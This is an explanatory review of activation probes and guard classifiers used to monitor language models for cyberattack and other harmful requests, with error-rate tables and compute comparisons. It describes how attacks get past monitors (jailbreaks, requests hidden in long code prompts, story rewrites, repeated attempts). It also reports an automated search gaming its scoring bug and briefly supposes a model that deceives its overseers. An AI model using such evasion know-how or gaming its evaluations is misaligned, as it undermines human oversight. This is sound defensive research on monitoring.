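Far more people have a good reason to ask how cyberattacks work than how to make a biological weapon. Companies hire people to break into their own systems, students study famous break-ins, and programmers look for flaws in their code. The attack prompts in Google's tests include a question about how to carry out an SQL injection, which means entering database commands into a website's input fields. A student on a security course might ask the same question. Attack requests also resemble ordinary coding requests, which are even more common, so a slightly oversensitive monitor will wrongly flag many programmers' requests.

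Whether a request is harmful often depends on who is asking, which the text may not reveal. Google now handles part of this problem by vetting customers. In *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders*, Kovacs (2026) reports that Google first released Gemini 4 Argon to selected security professionals, who can use it without guardrails. A monitor for the general public still has to judge by the request.

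### How Google tested the monitors

The probes use activations from a layer halfway through Gemini 2.5 Flash, and they classify only requests. None of the 3,175 training examples was a long prompt, and only 41 were attacks spread over several turns of conversation.

For comparison, the researchers used three language models as guard classifiers: Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and the smaller Flash-Lite. Each received a fixed instruction followed by the request and returned a verdict. The researchers also tried eight other instructions, but none gave both fewer misses and fewer false alarms than the original.

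The test had nine groups of prompts, and the researchers gave each group's error rate a weight:

| Test group | Error | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary coding requests | false alarm | 50 |
| Ordinary coding requests amid public code, over 900,000 tokens on average | false alarm | 50 |
| Harmless security questions | false alarm | 2 |
| Harmless security conversations | false alarm | 2 |
| Short attack requests | miss | 5 |
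| Attack requests placed in a very long prompt full of code | miss | 5 |
| Conversations that begin innocently and turn into attacks | miss | 5 |
| Attack requests disguised with known jailbreaks | miss | 5 |
| Attack requests that Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote as part of a story | miss | 5 |

The weighted error is a weighted average of the error rates. A false alarm on ordinary traffic counts ten times as much as a miss because attacks are so rare. A false alarm on a security question counts less than half as much as a miss because Google considers occasional false alarms on these questions acceptable.

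The researchers set each probe's threshold on separate data, where the ordinary requests had nothing to do with coding. They then tested the probes on coding requests to see whether the thresholds still worked on a different kind of traffic.

### Why averaging fails on long prompts

The simplest probe in the study, the mean linear probe, averages its token totals over the whole prompt. Suppose an attack request has 20 incriminating tokens with a total of +6 each, and every other token has a total of −4. In a 30-token prompt, the average is (20 × 6 + 10 × −4)/30 = +2.7, which gives a score of 0.94.

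In a prompt of 100,000 tokens, the same request gives an average of (20 × 6 + 99,980 × −4)/100,000 = −3.998. A harmless prompt of that length would average −4. No threshold can reliably separate the two, because harmless prompts differ from one another by far more than 0.002. To raise the average to zero, the 20 tokens would need totals of about 20,000 each.

The **attention probe** is meant to solve this by weighting some tokens more than others. It first passes each activation through a small neural network with two layers of 100 units, which produces a shorter list of numbers, y. For an activation of 8,192 numbers, this takes about 1.7 million operations per token, which is a hundred times as many as a linear probe uses but about a ten-thousandth as many as a guard classifier with 8 billion parameters.

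The probe then computes two numbers for each token j. One, v·y_j, measures how harmful the token looks, and the other, q·y_j, determines how much it counts. The probe learns the lists v and q in training. The result is a weighted average over all tokens:

z = sum of [e^(q·y_j) × (v·y_j)] / sum of e^(q·y_j)

The probe typically does this with ten pairs of q and v, called heads, and adds the results. An attention probe learns its own token weights and computes them from the activations. It uses the same kind of formula as the language model's attention, but does not read the model's attention weights.

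On long prompts, even very unequal weights aren't enough. Suppose q·y is 6 for the incriminating tokens and 0 for the others, so that each incriminating token has e^6, or about 403, times the weight of any other token. The 20 incriminating tokens then have 99.9% of the weight in the 30-token prompt. In a prompt of 100,000 tokens they have 7.5%, and the average is −3.3. In a prompt of a million tokens they have 0.8%.

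**MultiMax**, which Kramár and colleagues introduce, drops the average and takes the highest value that each head finds anywhere in the prompt:

z = sum over heads of [highest v·y_j among all tokens]

Adding harmless text to a prompt doesn't lower its maximum token score. But a single stray token can trigger a monitor that uses the maximum, and this is more likely in a long prompt.

The **maximum of rolling means** is a compromise. The probe applies the attention formula to ten tokens at a time, sliding along the prompt, and keeps the highest result:

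z = highest value, over all positions t, of the weighted average of v·y_j for tokens t−9 to t

As before, the weights are e^(q·y_j) and the probe uses ten heads. The next table shows all four methods applied to the example, with one head each.

| Prompt | Plain average | Attention probe | MultiMax | Rolling means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 incriminating tokens among 30 | +2.7 | +6.0 | +6.0 | +6.0 |
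| 20 incriminating tokens among 100,000 | −4.0 | −3.3 | +6.0 | +6.0 |
| One stray token at +6 among 100,000, with normal weight | −4.0 | −4.0 | +6.0 | −3.0 |
| One stray token at +6 among 100,000, with 403 times the weight | −4.0 | −4.0 | +6.0 | +5.8 |

As the last row shows, a stray token that also has a high weight dominates the other nine tokens in its rolling-mean window. The Claude probe takes a plain average over its window, which suppresses such a token but also dilutes a very short harmful passage.

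These probes can also run while a text is growing. With each new token, an attention probe can update its average by the rule

new average = old average + β × (v·y − old average)

where β is the new token's share of all the weight so far. It has to store only two numbers per head. The rolling version also stores the last ten tokens' values.

### What the probes caught

The table gives the main results, in percent. The selected probe is the version of rolling means that the researchers chose for further experiments.

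| Monitor | False alarms, short ordinary | False alarms, long ordinary | Missed, long attacks | Missed, known jailbreaks | Missed, rewritten attacks | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3 | 0.7 | 6.06 | 8.74 | 20.65 | 2.04 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.2 | 0.2 | 13.42 | 10.64 | 33.87 | 2.21 |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 0.6 | 1.17 | 1.34 | 3.33 | 35.50 | 2.38 |
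| Rolling-means probe, scored with MultiMax | 0.5 | 1.85 | 1.73 | 3.58 | 22.97 | 2.50 |
| Selected probe | 0.7 | 1.23 | 3.03 | 2.41 | 42.46 | 2.64 |
| Attention probe | 0.3 | 0.0 | 87.88 | 2.40 | 43.39 | 3.53 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.7 | 0.2 | 55.41 | 10.64 | 41.76 | 3.71 |
| MultiMax probe | 0.3 | 7.76 | 0.4 | 5.17 | 44.78 | 5.35 |
| Mean linear probe | 1.05 | 0.5 | 99.13 | 70.48 | 47.56 | 6.18 |

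The percentages for long attacks are based on 231 prompts, of which the mean linear probe missed 229, the attention probe 203 and the selected probe 7. Kramár and colleagues write that the attention probe raises too many false alarms on long prompts. In their main results, however, it raised no false alarms on 812 long prompts and missed most of the attacks, which is what dilution would produce.

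MultiMax, by contrast, caught nearly every long attack but flagged almost 8% of long ordinary prompts. A version with 20 heads flagged 82% of them. The moving-average probe from the Claude study behaved similarly, flagging 13.55% of long ordinary prompts and 75% of harmless security conversations.

The comparison is probably unfair to the linear probes. The researchers had tuned their training procedure for much larger probes, and their linear probe had a median AUROC of 0.81 on a set of public classification tasks, while a linear probe from an earlier study reached about 0.95 on the same tasks. Better training might well have reduced the linear probe's misses on short prompts and jailbreaks. It would not have helped the mean probe on prompts of a million tokens, because the averaging itself removes the signal.

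The long attacks are also artificial. The researchers put a short attack request at the start or end of a large body of public code, or just before its last section. That suits a probe that detects a few suspicious tokens in a row. An attacker could instead spread the request over the whole prompt, and these results are little evidence of how well a ten-token window would work in that case.

### Training on long prompts

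The attention probe can learn to handle long prompts if its training data includes them. With such data, it missed 1.34% of long attacks, and its weighted error fell from 3.53% to 2.38%, slightly better than the selected probe's. But training cost 22 times as much. If each activation had 8,192 numbers of two bytes each, the activations for one million-token prompt would fill 16 gigabytes, as much as the parameters of an 8-billion-parameter model. The full set of activations did not fit in the memory of Google's accelerator chips, so the researchers had to build software that moved the data in and out during training.

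The 22-fold increase applies only to training a probe, not to handling each user request. But it adds up during development, because the researchers trained each design from 100 different random starting points and kept the version that did best on separate data. Searching through thousands of designs multiplies the amount of training again. Changing the formula gave nearly the same accuracy with short training data, so it is more practical for a team that is still experimenting.

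### Whether probes beat language models

In the study's main results, Flash and Pro had a lower weighted error than every probe. This contradicts two claims in the latest version, which still describes the selected probe as better than language models at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost, and also states that the rolling-means probe scored with MultiMax outperforms all the language models. The study's more modest claim that the best probes perform comparably to Flash and Pro is reasonable. The better probes do beat Flash-Lite, mainly because it missed more than half of the long attacks.

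Small differences in these totals mean little. One extra false alarm among the 812 long ordinary prompts raises the weighted error by about 0.05 percentage points, so 11 of them would account for the whole gap between Flash and the selected probe. The published error bars are also wide. A probe's error bars show how much its result would change with another 100 random starting points, while a language model's show the uncertainty from having a limited number of test prompts. That uncertainty affects the probes too, but their error bars don't include it.

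The published totals also don't match the stated weight of 5 for a miss. They match the individual error rates only if that weight is 2, so a false alarm on ordinary traffic counted 25 times as much as a miss. With the stated weights, the error would be about 3.1% for Flash, 4.2% for Pro and 4.2% for the selected probe. Flash would still have the lowest error, by a larger margin over the selected probe.

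The ranking changes if misses count much less. The researchers originally gave a miss a fifth of its later weight, and on that measure the selected probe had an error of 0.88%, against 0.94% for Pro and 1.32% for Flash. Researchers can adjust a probe's threshold to suit the weights, while the language models in this test gave only a yes or no. But raising the threshold made the probe miss 39% of the conversations that turned into attacks and 70% of the rewritten attacks. The researchers abandoned this weighting because of such high miss rates.

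The evidence that some probe designs are better than others is much stronger. When the researchers repeatedly resampled their training runs, the selected probe beat both linear probes every time and the plain attention probe more than 99% of the time. Choosing the best random starting point instead of a typical one lowered the weighted error by 0.8 percentage points on average, while switching from the mean linear probe to the best design lowered it by 3.9 points in typical runs.

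### Consulting Flash only on uncertain cases

The selected probe missed far fewer known jailbreaks than Flash, but Flash missed about half as many rewritten attacks and half as many of the conversations that turned into attacks. Because the two make different mistakes, Kramár and colleagues combine them in their two-threshold cascade, in which Flash decides only the cases that the probe scores between the thresholds. A score above the upper threshold is final, so a false alarm that scores that high gets no second check. In Claude's cascade, by contrast, a guard classifier checks every exchange that the probe flags.

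To find good thresholds, the researchers sort labelled prompts by probe score and start with a cascade that sends every prompt to Flash. They then use the probe to classify prompts from the two ends of the list, treating the lowest scores as harmless and the highest as harmful. At each step they choose the end that adds the least error per Flash call avoided. The total error falls at first, because the probe is sometimes right about extreme cases that Flash gets wrong. It rises once the probe has to classify prompts near the middle.

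At its best setting, the cascade sent about 8% of cases to Flash. It had a lower error than either monitor alone and cost roughly a fiftieth as much as running Flash on everything. If every call cost the same, sending 8% of cases to Flash would give only a 12.5-fold saving. An appendix gives the share as about 3%, which would still give only a 33-fold saving. Differences in prompt length could explain the rest of the gap, because a prompt of 900,000 tokens costs hundreds of times as much to check as a short one. The saving therefore depends mainly on how many long prompts reach Flash.

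The saving is large on any of these figures. The gain in accuracy is less certain because the error bars overlap and the researchers picked the best point from the test results. Flash was a better second stage than Pro at every cost level, even though the calculation left out the cost of Pro's reasoning tokens.

An operator with a fixed budget could meet it exactly by choosing at random between two pairs of thresholds, but an attacker could then resubmit the same request until the random choice was favourable. The cascade with the lowest error needs no randomness, so the probe always treats a repeated request the same way.

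### Searching for designs automatically

Kramár and colleagues also searched for probe designs with AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and builds on the versions that score best. The search started from an attention probe and covered about 2,500 designs. Early on, AlphaEvolve rediscovered MultiMax and added a learned weight for each head. The final design is more complicated and uses both the highest and the lowest value that each head computes across the prompt.

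AlphaEvolve's final design closed about half the gap between the attention probe and a perfect monitor on the measure used in the search. In the main test the improvement was smaller, from 3.53% to 2.53%. The researchers think some of the apparent progress came from lucky random starting points. The final design had the lowest false alarm rate on short ordinary requests, 0.1%, and missed 4.76% of long attacks. But AlphaEvolve had used some long prompts to score its candidates, while the researchers' own designs were evaluated on long prompts only in the final test. Even with this advantage, AlphaEvolve's design performed no better overall than the selected probe, which came out ahead in 51% of the resampled comparisons.

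When the researchers used AlphaEvolve to improve their automated attacks, the search also exploited mistakes in its instructions. A missing answer counted as a successful attack, so the search sometimes produced prompts long enough to crash the servers. The researchers fixed this by counting a missing answer as a failure. They recommend starting with short searches and tracking measures that the search does not optimize.

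### Attacks that still get through

No monitor with a tolerable false alarm rate caught all the known jailbreaks. The selected probe missed 2.41% of the 17,108 requests disguised with publicly available methods, or about 410. Even a low miss rate matters because an attacker needs only one disguise that works. The researchers suspect that wrong labels explain some of the misses, but they still judge every monitor to be far from reliable.

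Rewritten attacks were much harder to catch. Gemini 2.5 Pro turned each attack request into a story containing it. This could easily have made some requests harmless, so a language model compared each answer with a baseline, the answer a version of Gemini without safety training gave to the original request. An attack counted as successful only if the monitor did not flag it and the answer was at least as harmful as the baseline. After AlphaEvolve improved the rewriting instructions, the success rate for single attempts rose from 20% to 26%.

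The researchers also let the attacking model see the results of its earlier attempts and try again, for up to ten rounds. This worked no better than ten fresh attempts, but ten fresh attempts are already effective. If every request had the same 26% chance of success each time, at least one of ten attempts would succeed 95% of the time. The real figure would be lower because some requests are harder to disguise than others. Kramár and colleagues conclude that their probes do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the monitor, and they present monitoring as a supplement to measures aimed at individual users. Repeated attempts may make those measures more effective, since each failed attempt can leave a flag on the attacker's account.

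### Probes in deployed Gemini models

Google has put probes against cyberattack requests into the public versions of Gemini, and the study informed their design. Shah and Farquhar (2026) wrote in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* that their safety team at Google DeepMind helped build these production safeguards. They describe adding probes as quite complex because it affects many parts of Google's infrastructure. A guard classifier can run as a separate service that receives only text, but a probe needs activations from inside the software that runs the model. A count of operations doesn't include this engineering work. Shah and Farquhar credit Google's Frontier Safety Framework, its policy on severe risks, with getting the company to start well before it needed the probes.

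Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) has separate sections on runtime safeguards and on how well the model's misuse safeguards resist jailbreaks for cyberattacks. Neither Kramár and colleagues nor Shah and Farquhar disclose which probe design Gemini uses, where Google sets the thresholds or how much live traffic the probes flag.

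## Probes and guard classifiers compared on open models

Only Anthropic and Google can read the activations of Claude and Gemini, so nobody else can repeat their tests. Anyone can download the parameters of an open model, so independent researchers can train a probe on it and compare the probe with guard classifiers on the same text. In the tests published since 2025, the best guard classifiers were usually more accurate, and the probes used far less compute. The size of both gaps depends heavily on how the researchers set up the comparison.

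### Recognising high-stakes conversations

McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, trained probes to recognise conversations in which a model's answer could have serious consequences. This category is broader than attacks and includes, for example, a worried patient's question about medication. Because a flagged user may mean no harm, a flag would normally lead to a closer check rather than a refusal.

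OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the training data. When the researchers asked it directly for high- and low-stakes messages, the messages relied too much on giveaway words, so they split the work into three steps. GPT-4o first invented pairs of situations. In one pair, a class finds that a chemical plant is polluting the sea, and another class loses interest in its compost bin. It then wrote a message for each situation, keeping the two messages in a pair as similar as possible but varying the tone, length, style and language between pairs. Finally, it rated the stakes of each message and its own confidence in the rating. The researchers removed ambiguous messages and those with the most revealing words, which left about 8,000. A classifier that only counts words still reached 88.9% accuracy on the training data, so a probe could have learned little more than vocabulary. But on real conversations,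 the probes did much better than a classifier based on word statistics.

The test used 6,461 conversations from six existing collections, including medical reports, posts about mental health and attempts to provoke harmful answers. GPT-4o labelled these too, so a probe could do well by learning how GPT-4o labels stakes, though human reviewers mostly agreed with the labels. The researchers again removed ambiguous cases and made half of each collection high-stakes, which makes the test easier than monitoring live traffic.

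All the main probes read layer 31 of the 80 layers in Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta. They differ in how they combine the token totals:

- The mean, maximum and last-token probes each use the total their name describes.
- The rolling probe takes the highest average over any 40 consecutive tokens.
- The attention probe learns a separate set of weights for how much each token counts, like Google's but without the small neural network.
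- The softmax probe weights each token by its own total s, in proportion to e^(s/5). A token at +6 therefore counts about seven times as much as one at −4.

The attention, softmax and mean probes did best, with similar results, and the last-token probe did worst. Google's researchers found that averaging fails, but they were trying to detect a short attack in a prompt of up to a million tokens. The texts in this comparison had at most 4,000 tokens, and the stakes often depended on the whole conversation.

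For comparison, the researchers used Llama and Gemma models with 1 to 70 billion parameters as guard classifiers. They gave some only an instruction and compared the probabilities of two ready-made replies, one calling the conversation high-stakes and the other low-stakes. This avoided refusals. They fine-tuned others, training the whole model further on the same 8,000 messages as the probes.

The attention probe had an average AUROC of 0.916. It beat all the 1-billion-parameter models and some with 8 or 12 billion, but lost to a fine-tuned Llama model with 8 billion parameters and to the largest prompted models. The best of these was the prompted Llama-3.3-70B, though its published AUROC is 0.929 in one appendix and 0.970 in another.

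At a 1% false positive rate, the best probe caught 43% of high-stakes conversations and the best language model caught 55%, so neither is good enough to act on alone. The prompted 8-billion-parameter Llama model also caught more than the probe at this rate, despite its lower AUROC. The probe's results also varied between datasets, and on mental health posts it did worse than nearly all the language models, for reasons the researchers could not identify.

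Hand-written tests exposed some simple mistakes by the probe. It flagged a question about collecting a food delivery through the emergency exit, but stopped flagging it when the researchers removed the word "emergency". Jokes lowered the probe's score for some serious requests. So did opening with a harmless request, such as asking for a travel itinerary before asking for advice on harassing people.

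Adding just 32 labelled conversations from the intended use, taken from the test collections' development data, improved the probes a lot. With more of them, the probes overtook the prompted 70-billion-parameter model. The fine-tuned language models did not get the same extra examples, so this result doesn't show which kind of monitor benefits more.

McKenzie and colleagues also built a cascade. Conversations whose probe scores are closest to the median go to a language model, and the cascade averages its score with the probe's. When the fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter model checked 40% of conversations, the cascade did as well as that model checking all of them. Even some language models weaker than the probe improved its results, which suggests that the two kinds of monitor make different mistakes. *Activation Monitoring*, a 2024 study, had already reported that the errors of probes were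 uncorrelated with those of text classifiers.

The median rule works only because half the test conversations were high-stakes, so the median falls between the two groups. If one exchange in 100,000 were harmful, the median exchange would be clearly harmless, and the language model would mostly check ordinary chat. The researchers advise against using the rule in deployment.

### What a factor of a million counts

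The study estimates that the attention probe uses six orders of magnitude less computation than a language model. It counts 16,384 operations per token for the probe, about 120,000 times fewer than for a model with 1 billion parameters, 980,000 times fewer than for one with 8 billion, and 8.5 million times fewer than for the 70-billion-parameter model.

This count slightly favours the probe. An attention probe multiplies each activation by two lists of weights, which takes 32,768 operations if multiplications and additions are counted separately, as they are for the language models. Using this figure would halve the probe's millionfold advantage, but that makes no practical difference.

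How the comparison counts shared computation matters much more. The probe's count leaves out Llama-3.3-70B's own forward pass, about 140 billion operations per token, because the model is already answering the user. That is reasonable, but when the same model acts as a guard classifier, its count includes reading the whole conversation again. If the question about stakes came at the end of the original conversation, the guard could reuse nearly all of that computation too. McKenzie and colleagues mention this option but did not test how well it works.

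### Delay, and two very different measures of accuracy

Probes have a far smaller advantage in delay. Llorente-Saguer measured guard classifiers at 50 to 90 milliseconds per prompt on an Nvidia RTX 3090, a desktop graphics card. A probe that shared the monitored model's forward pass added 4 milliseconds, and a standalone probe, which first had to run a language model to get activations, took 26.

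The 26-millisecond figure is weak evidence of how fast probes are in general. The main experiments used language models with only 0.5 to 1.3 billion parameters, and most of that time was probably spent on the model's forward pass. A standalone probe on a model with 9 billion parameters would take roughly as long as a guard classifier of that size.

Guard classifiers can also run faster than they did on the RTX 3090. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) describes one that produces a single token, "allow" or "block", and uses only a few billion parameters per token. Its median delay was 19 to 25 milliseconds, and 90% of calls finished within about 60 milliseconds. These figures exclude network delay, which a guard on a separate service adds in both directions. *Safety Beyond the Interface* cites measurements from 4 to 1,430 milliseconds per turn for different guard models, so the ratio of guard delay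 to probe delay depends on the guard and the hardware.

Llorente-Saguer also compared accuracy on 670 harmful and 750 harmless prompts:

| Monitor | AUROC | Recall at a 1% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuard, 7 billion parameters | 0.998 | 99.6% |
| Llama Guard 3, 8 billion | 0.994 | 93.2% |
| Optimised linear probe, average over 12 small models | 0.982 | 79.7% |
| Difference between average activations, same models | 0.975 | 70.6% |
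| Latent Guard, an existing activation probe | 0.959 | 57.6% |
| ShieldGemma, 9 billion | 0.939 | 30.4% |

The two linear probes differ by only 0.007 in AUROC but by 9 percentage points in recall. At a 1% false positive rate, the threshold depends on only the seven or eight highest-scoring harmless prompts, so a few unusually high scores can greatly reduce a monitor's recall.

ShieldGemma performed worst on XSTest, a collection of harmless questions that sound dangerous. At a 1% false positive rate, it caught 80% to 95% of harmful prompts when the harmless prompts were ordinary instructions, but only 15% to 31% when they all came from XSTest. The optimised linear probe showed no sign of this problem, as its average AUROC was slightly higher with XSTest than with ordinary instructions.

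WildGuard had a recall of at least 97.5% on every combination of harmful and harmless prompts. But the test contained only single, undisguised English prompts, and the result does not hold for every kind of text. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) reports that WildGuard flagged 75% of the harmless prompts in OR-Bench that look harmful.

The probes were trained on just 200 prompts. Llorente-Saguer raised their average recall from 81% to 91% on four models trained to follow instructions by wrapping each prompt in the model's usual chat format and having the probes read only the last token. That is close to Llama Guard 3's recall but well below WildGuard's.

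### Where text monitors win

In *When Do Model Internals Help?*, Guan, Chen and Pan (2026) trained probes and a guard classifier on the same data. They studied both controlling what a model does and monitoring what it has done. For control, they compared DPO, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, with methods that alter the model's activations while it writes. DPO gave the best overall protection against jailbreaks, and altering activations was competitive mainly when training data were scarce but high-quality.

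The researchers trained four probes on layer 48 of Alibaba's open model Qwen2.5-32B, using 20,000 exchanges labelled safe or unsafe. They also fine-tuned a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters on the same number of exchanges from the same source. They compared these with Qwen3Guard-Stream, a ready-made guard classifier with 4 billion parameters, on Qwen2.5-32B's own answers to two kinds of jailbreak.

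The researchers scored the complete answers, then separately tested each monitor as it received the answer bit by bit. The table gives results for thresholds intended to produce a false positive rate of 1% on complete answers and 5% on answers received bit by bit. The last column shows how far into the answer the first alarm typically came.

| Monitor | AUROC, complete | Recall, complete | False positives, complete | Recall, growing | False positives, growing | Median first alarm |
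|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean probe | 0.982 | 89.6% | 3.9% | 90.8% | 8.1% | 29% |
| Last-token probe | 0.972 | 73.7% | 2.5% | 61.8% | 14.5% | 26% |
| Rolling probe | 0.971 | 92.8% | 6.8% | 91.3% | 1.7% | 14% |
| Attention probe | 0.965 | 85.5% | 3.9% | 82.4% | 4.7% | 15% |
| Fine-tuned Qwen | 0.995 | 92.8% | 0.2% | 57.5% | 16.3% | 16% |
| Qwen3Guard | 0.996 | 95.1% | 2.1% | 94.8% | 5.8% | 3% |

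The fine-tuned guard and the rolling probe each caught 92.8% of the harmful complete answers, but the guard wrongly flagged about 1 of the 483 safe ones and the probe about 33. That difference is large for monitors with AUROCs of 0.995 and 0.971, and unequal training data can't explain it.

The fine-tuned guard, however, did badly on unfinished answers, with more false alarms and far lower recall than the rolling probe. Qwen3Guard, built for text that is still being generated, caught the most harmful answers and raised the earliest alarms. The rolling probe caught slightly fewer but flagged only about 3 of 172 safe answers, compared with 10 for Qwen3Guard. With so few false alarms, it is hard to tell which would do better at the same false positive rate. The study also did not mark where the harm began, so even an early alarm may come after the first harmful sentence.

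The compute advantage was as large as in the McKenzie study. The rolling probe needed about 4.5 million operations for an average exchange, while Qwen3Guard needed 3.4 trillion, roughly 760,000 times as many.

### Replaying text through another model

That advantage disappears when the answer comes from a different model than the one the probe was trained on. A probe normally works only on the activations of its own model, so to check another model's answer, an operator has to feed the finished conversation through the probe's model and read the activations there.

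Guan and colleagues replayed answers from Qwen2.5-1.5B through a much larger model with 32 billion parameters. This takes about 64 billion operations per token, eight times as many as running Qwen3Guard and over 20 times as many as generating the text with the small model.

Replay also made the probes less accurate. The rolling probe still reached an AUROC of 0.962, close to the fine-tuned guard's 0.968. The mean probe, which had the highest AUROC of the four on Qwen2.5-32B's own answers, caught only 24% of the harmful replayed answers at a threshold meant to give a 5% false positive rate. On answers from a 4-billion-parameter reasoning model, the rolling probe fell to 0.887, while the fine-tuned guard reached 0.955. The probe did worse even though the replayed text included the model's hidden reasoning, which the guard classifiers did not receive.

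A probe with replay is a kind of guard classifier. A separate language model processes the text from scratch, and a weighted sum of its activations gives a score. Those activations belong to the model that reads the text, so they can't contain anything about the internal state of the model that wrote it except what the text reveals.

A further experiment tested separately whether it helps to see a model's reasoning and whether it helps to read its activations. The researchers used the reasoning model's hidden reasoning to predict, before it answered, whether its answer would be harmful. The rolling probe reached an AUROC of 0.696 on replayed activations, while the two guards reached 0.672 and 0.649 given the same reasoning as text. When the researchers compared only different attempts at the same prompt, the guards were clearly better than the probe. The useful information was in the reasoning,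 and reading activations gave no consistent advantage over reading the text.

The study also used replay to test how much harm a monitor's flags can prevent. Further training on harmless data had raised the jailbreak success rate against a DPO-trained model from 5.8% to 50%. Replacing every answer that the rolling probe flagged with a refusal lowered that rate to 4.2%, while refusals of harmless prompts rose from 10.8% to 12.4%. Blocking works just as well with text monitors. On a smaller model, Qwen3Guard missed slightly fewer attacks than the probe and raised fewer false alarms. It also needed less compute here, because the probe required replay.

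### Buying accuracy with more computation

Some monitors add a moderate amount of computation, more than a probe, which adds almost none, but less than a full guard classifier. Tillman and Mossing (2025) compared two of these at OpenAI in *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*. They used a version of GPT-4o, which is not open, but the methods work on any model whose activations are available. The tasks were to detect harassment, violence, false answers to factual questions and negative film reviews.

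In prompted probing, as in Anthropic's suffix probe, the operator adds a question such as "Does the passage contain violence?" and a linear probe reads the last token's activation.

The amount of computation depends on whether the questions come before or after the conversation. Suppose an operator checks a 1,000-token conversation for ten kinds of content, with a 40-token question for each. If a question comes first, every later activation depends on it, so the model has to process the conversation ten times, for a total of about 10,400 tokens. If the questions come at the end, the model processes the conversation once and then each question separately, for a total of 1,400 tokens. Tillman and Mossing found that putting the questions at the end was almost as accurate.

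Their version still has to process the conversation again because it rewrites the messages as plain text inside a single request. Anthropic's suffix probe avoids this by adding the questions after the text Claude has already processed, so the only extra tokens in this example would be the 400 in the questions.

The other method uses a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that expresses each activation as a combination of a few patterns from a very large set. Ideally, each pattern corresponds to one recognisable idea. OpenAI's autoencoder had about 512,000 patterns, of which around 64 were active for any token, and was trained on 144 billion tokens. The monitor finds each pattern's highest value across all tokens in a passage. A linear probe then classifies the passage using the 1,000 patterns that differed most between the two classes in the training data.

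Taking the highest value over a passage works for these patterns but did not help with raw activations. This is probably because a single number in an activation has no clear meaning, so its maximum mixes unrelated things.

Most of the computation happens before deployment. If each activation had 8,192 numbers, calculating 1,000 patterns would take about 16 million operations per token, which is a thousand times as many as a linear probe needs and a thousandth of what an 8-billion-parameter guard needs. Calculating all 512,000 patterns would take about 8.4 billion, half as many as the guard. *Beyond Linear Probes* (2025) studies another intermediate option, polynomial probes, which add products of activation values to the weighted sum.

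Prompted probing was the best method when labelled examples were scarce. With plenty of examples, the autoencoder method was about as good, and both beat asking GPT-4o for a verdict. The largest gain was in detecting false answers. The autoencoder method worked less well when trained on English and tested on other languages, whereas prompted probing generally still worked well. Combining the two methods gave little further improvement.

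Unlike Tillman and Mossing, McKenzie and colleagues found that a prompted 70-billion-parameter model beat their probe until they trained the probe on examples from the test datasets. They attribute the difference partly to training data, since Tillman and Mossing's probes learned from the same kind of real text as the test, while theirs had to generalise from synthetic messages. McKenzie and colleagues also put more effort into finding good prompts for the language models, which Tillman and Mossing acknowledge they did not do.

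OpenAI's comparison also left out fine-tuned guard classifiers. Tillman and Mossing mention that a much smaller moderation model, fine-tuned on a larger dataset, matched or slightly exceeded their best methods on harassment and violence. They see a stronger case for activation methods when nobody plans to fine-tune a separate monitor for each task.

If a model had learned to deceive its overseers, asking it about its own answer could alert it that someone was checking and trigger a misleading response. A simple probe adds no text, so it can't alert the model this way.

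### What a fair comparison needs

Most of these studies only partly match the training data of the probes and the classifiers they compare. McKenzie and colleagues trained their probes and fine-tuned models on the same messages, then gave extra examples only to the probes. Llorente-Saguer compared probes trained on 200 prompts with off-the-shelf classifiers trained on other data. Guan and colleagues came closest to equal training data, and their probes did worse than the classifiers on complete answers but better on unfinished ones. *D²-Monitor* (2026), which tests monitors for language models that refine a whole text in repeated steps, also fine-tunes Llama Guard on the same data as its probes.

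To compare detectors fairly, their false positive rates have to match on the test data. At a threshold meant to give 5% false positives, Guan and colleagues' mean probe caught 98.6% of harmful answers and Qwen3Guard caught 96.8%. But the actual false positive rate was 19% for the probe and 5.6% for Qwen3Guard, so the probe's apparent lead came with over three times as many false alarms. Part of the problem was that the researchers had only 51 safe answers for setting thresholds, so a single false alarm changed the measured rate by about 2 percentage points.

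A guard's default threshold can distort the comparison in the other direction. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* tested monitors on breaches of regulations, a task that general guard classifiers were not made for. At its default threshold, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard-Gen had an F1 score of 0.158. (F1 combines recall with the share of flags that are correct, and 1 is perfect.) After the researchers reset the threshold using ten pairs of examples, it scored 0.804. The probe scored 0.895, so most of its initial lead came from the guard's default threshold.

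The harmless examples also need to resemble the requests the monitor will receive in use. *The Entanglement Wall* (2026) paired harmful requests with harmless ones on the same topics. Its main probes, using thresholds set on other data, blocked most of these harmless requests, though they had rarely raised false alarms on a different set of harmless prompts.

Monitors can also be compared with the model's own refusals, which require nothing extra. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) made this comparison at the same false positive rate. Latent Guard caught about 24% of harmful cases when it read the end of the user's request, fewer than the refusals did. When it read the tokens between the request and the model's answer, it caught about 44%, some 7 or 8 percentage points more than the refusals. Llama Guard 3 caught about 40%. A monitor with high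 recall may therefore be catching mostly requests that the model would have refused anyway.

Shared computation needs the same treatment for every monitor. Suppose Qwen2.5-32B has just written an answer, and the whole exchange has 1,000 tokens. By the usual rule of two operations per parameter, the monitors would add:

| Monitor | Added operations |
|---|---|
| Linear probe on the activations Qwen2.5-32B has already produced | about 10 million |
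| 40-token question added to the text Qwen2.5-32B has already processed | about 2.6 trillion |
| Separate guard classifier with 4 billion parameters | about 8 trillion |
| Probe that has to replay the exchange through Qwen2.5-32B | about 64 trillion |

Asking the large model the question takes less compute than running the small guard if the system has kept the intermediate results for the conversation. If a study counted the compute needed for the large model to reread everything, this method would be at the bottom of the table, next to replay.

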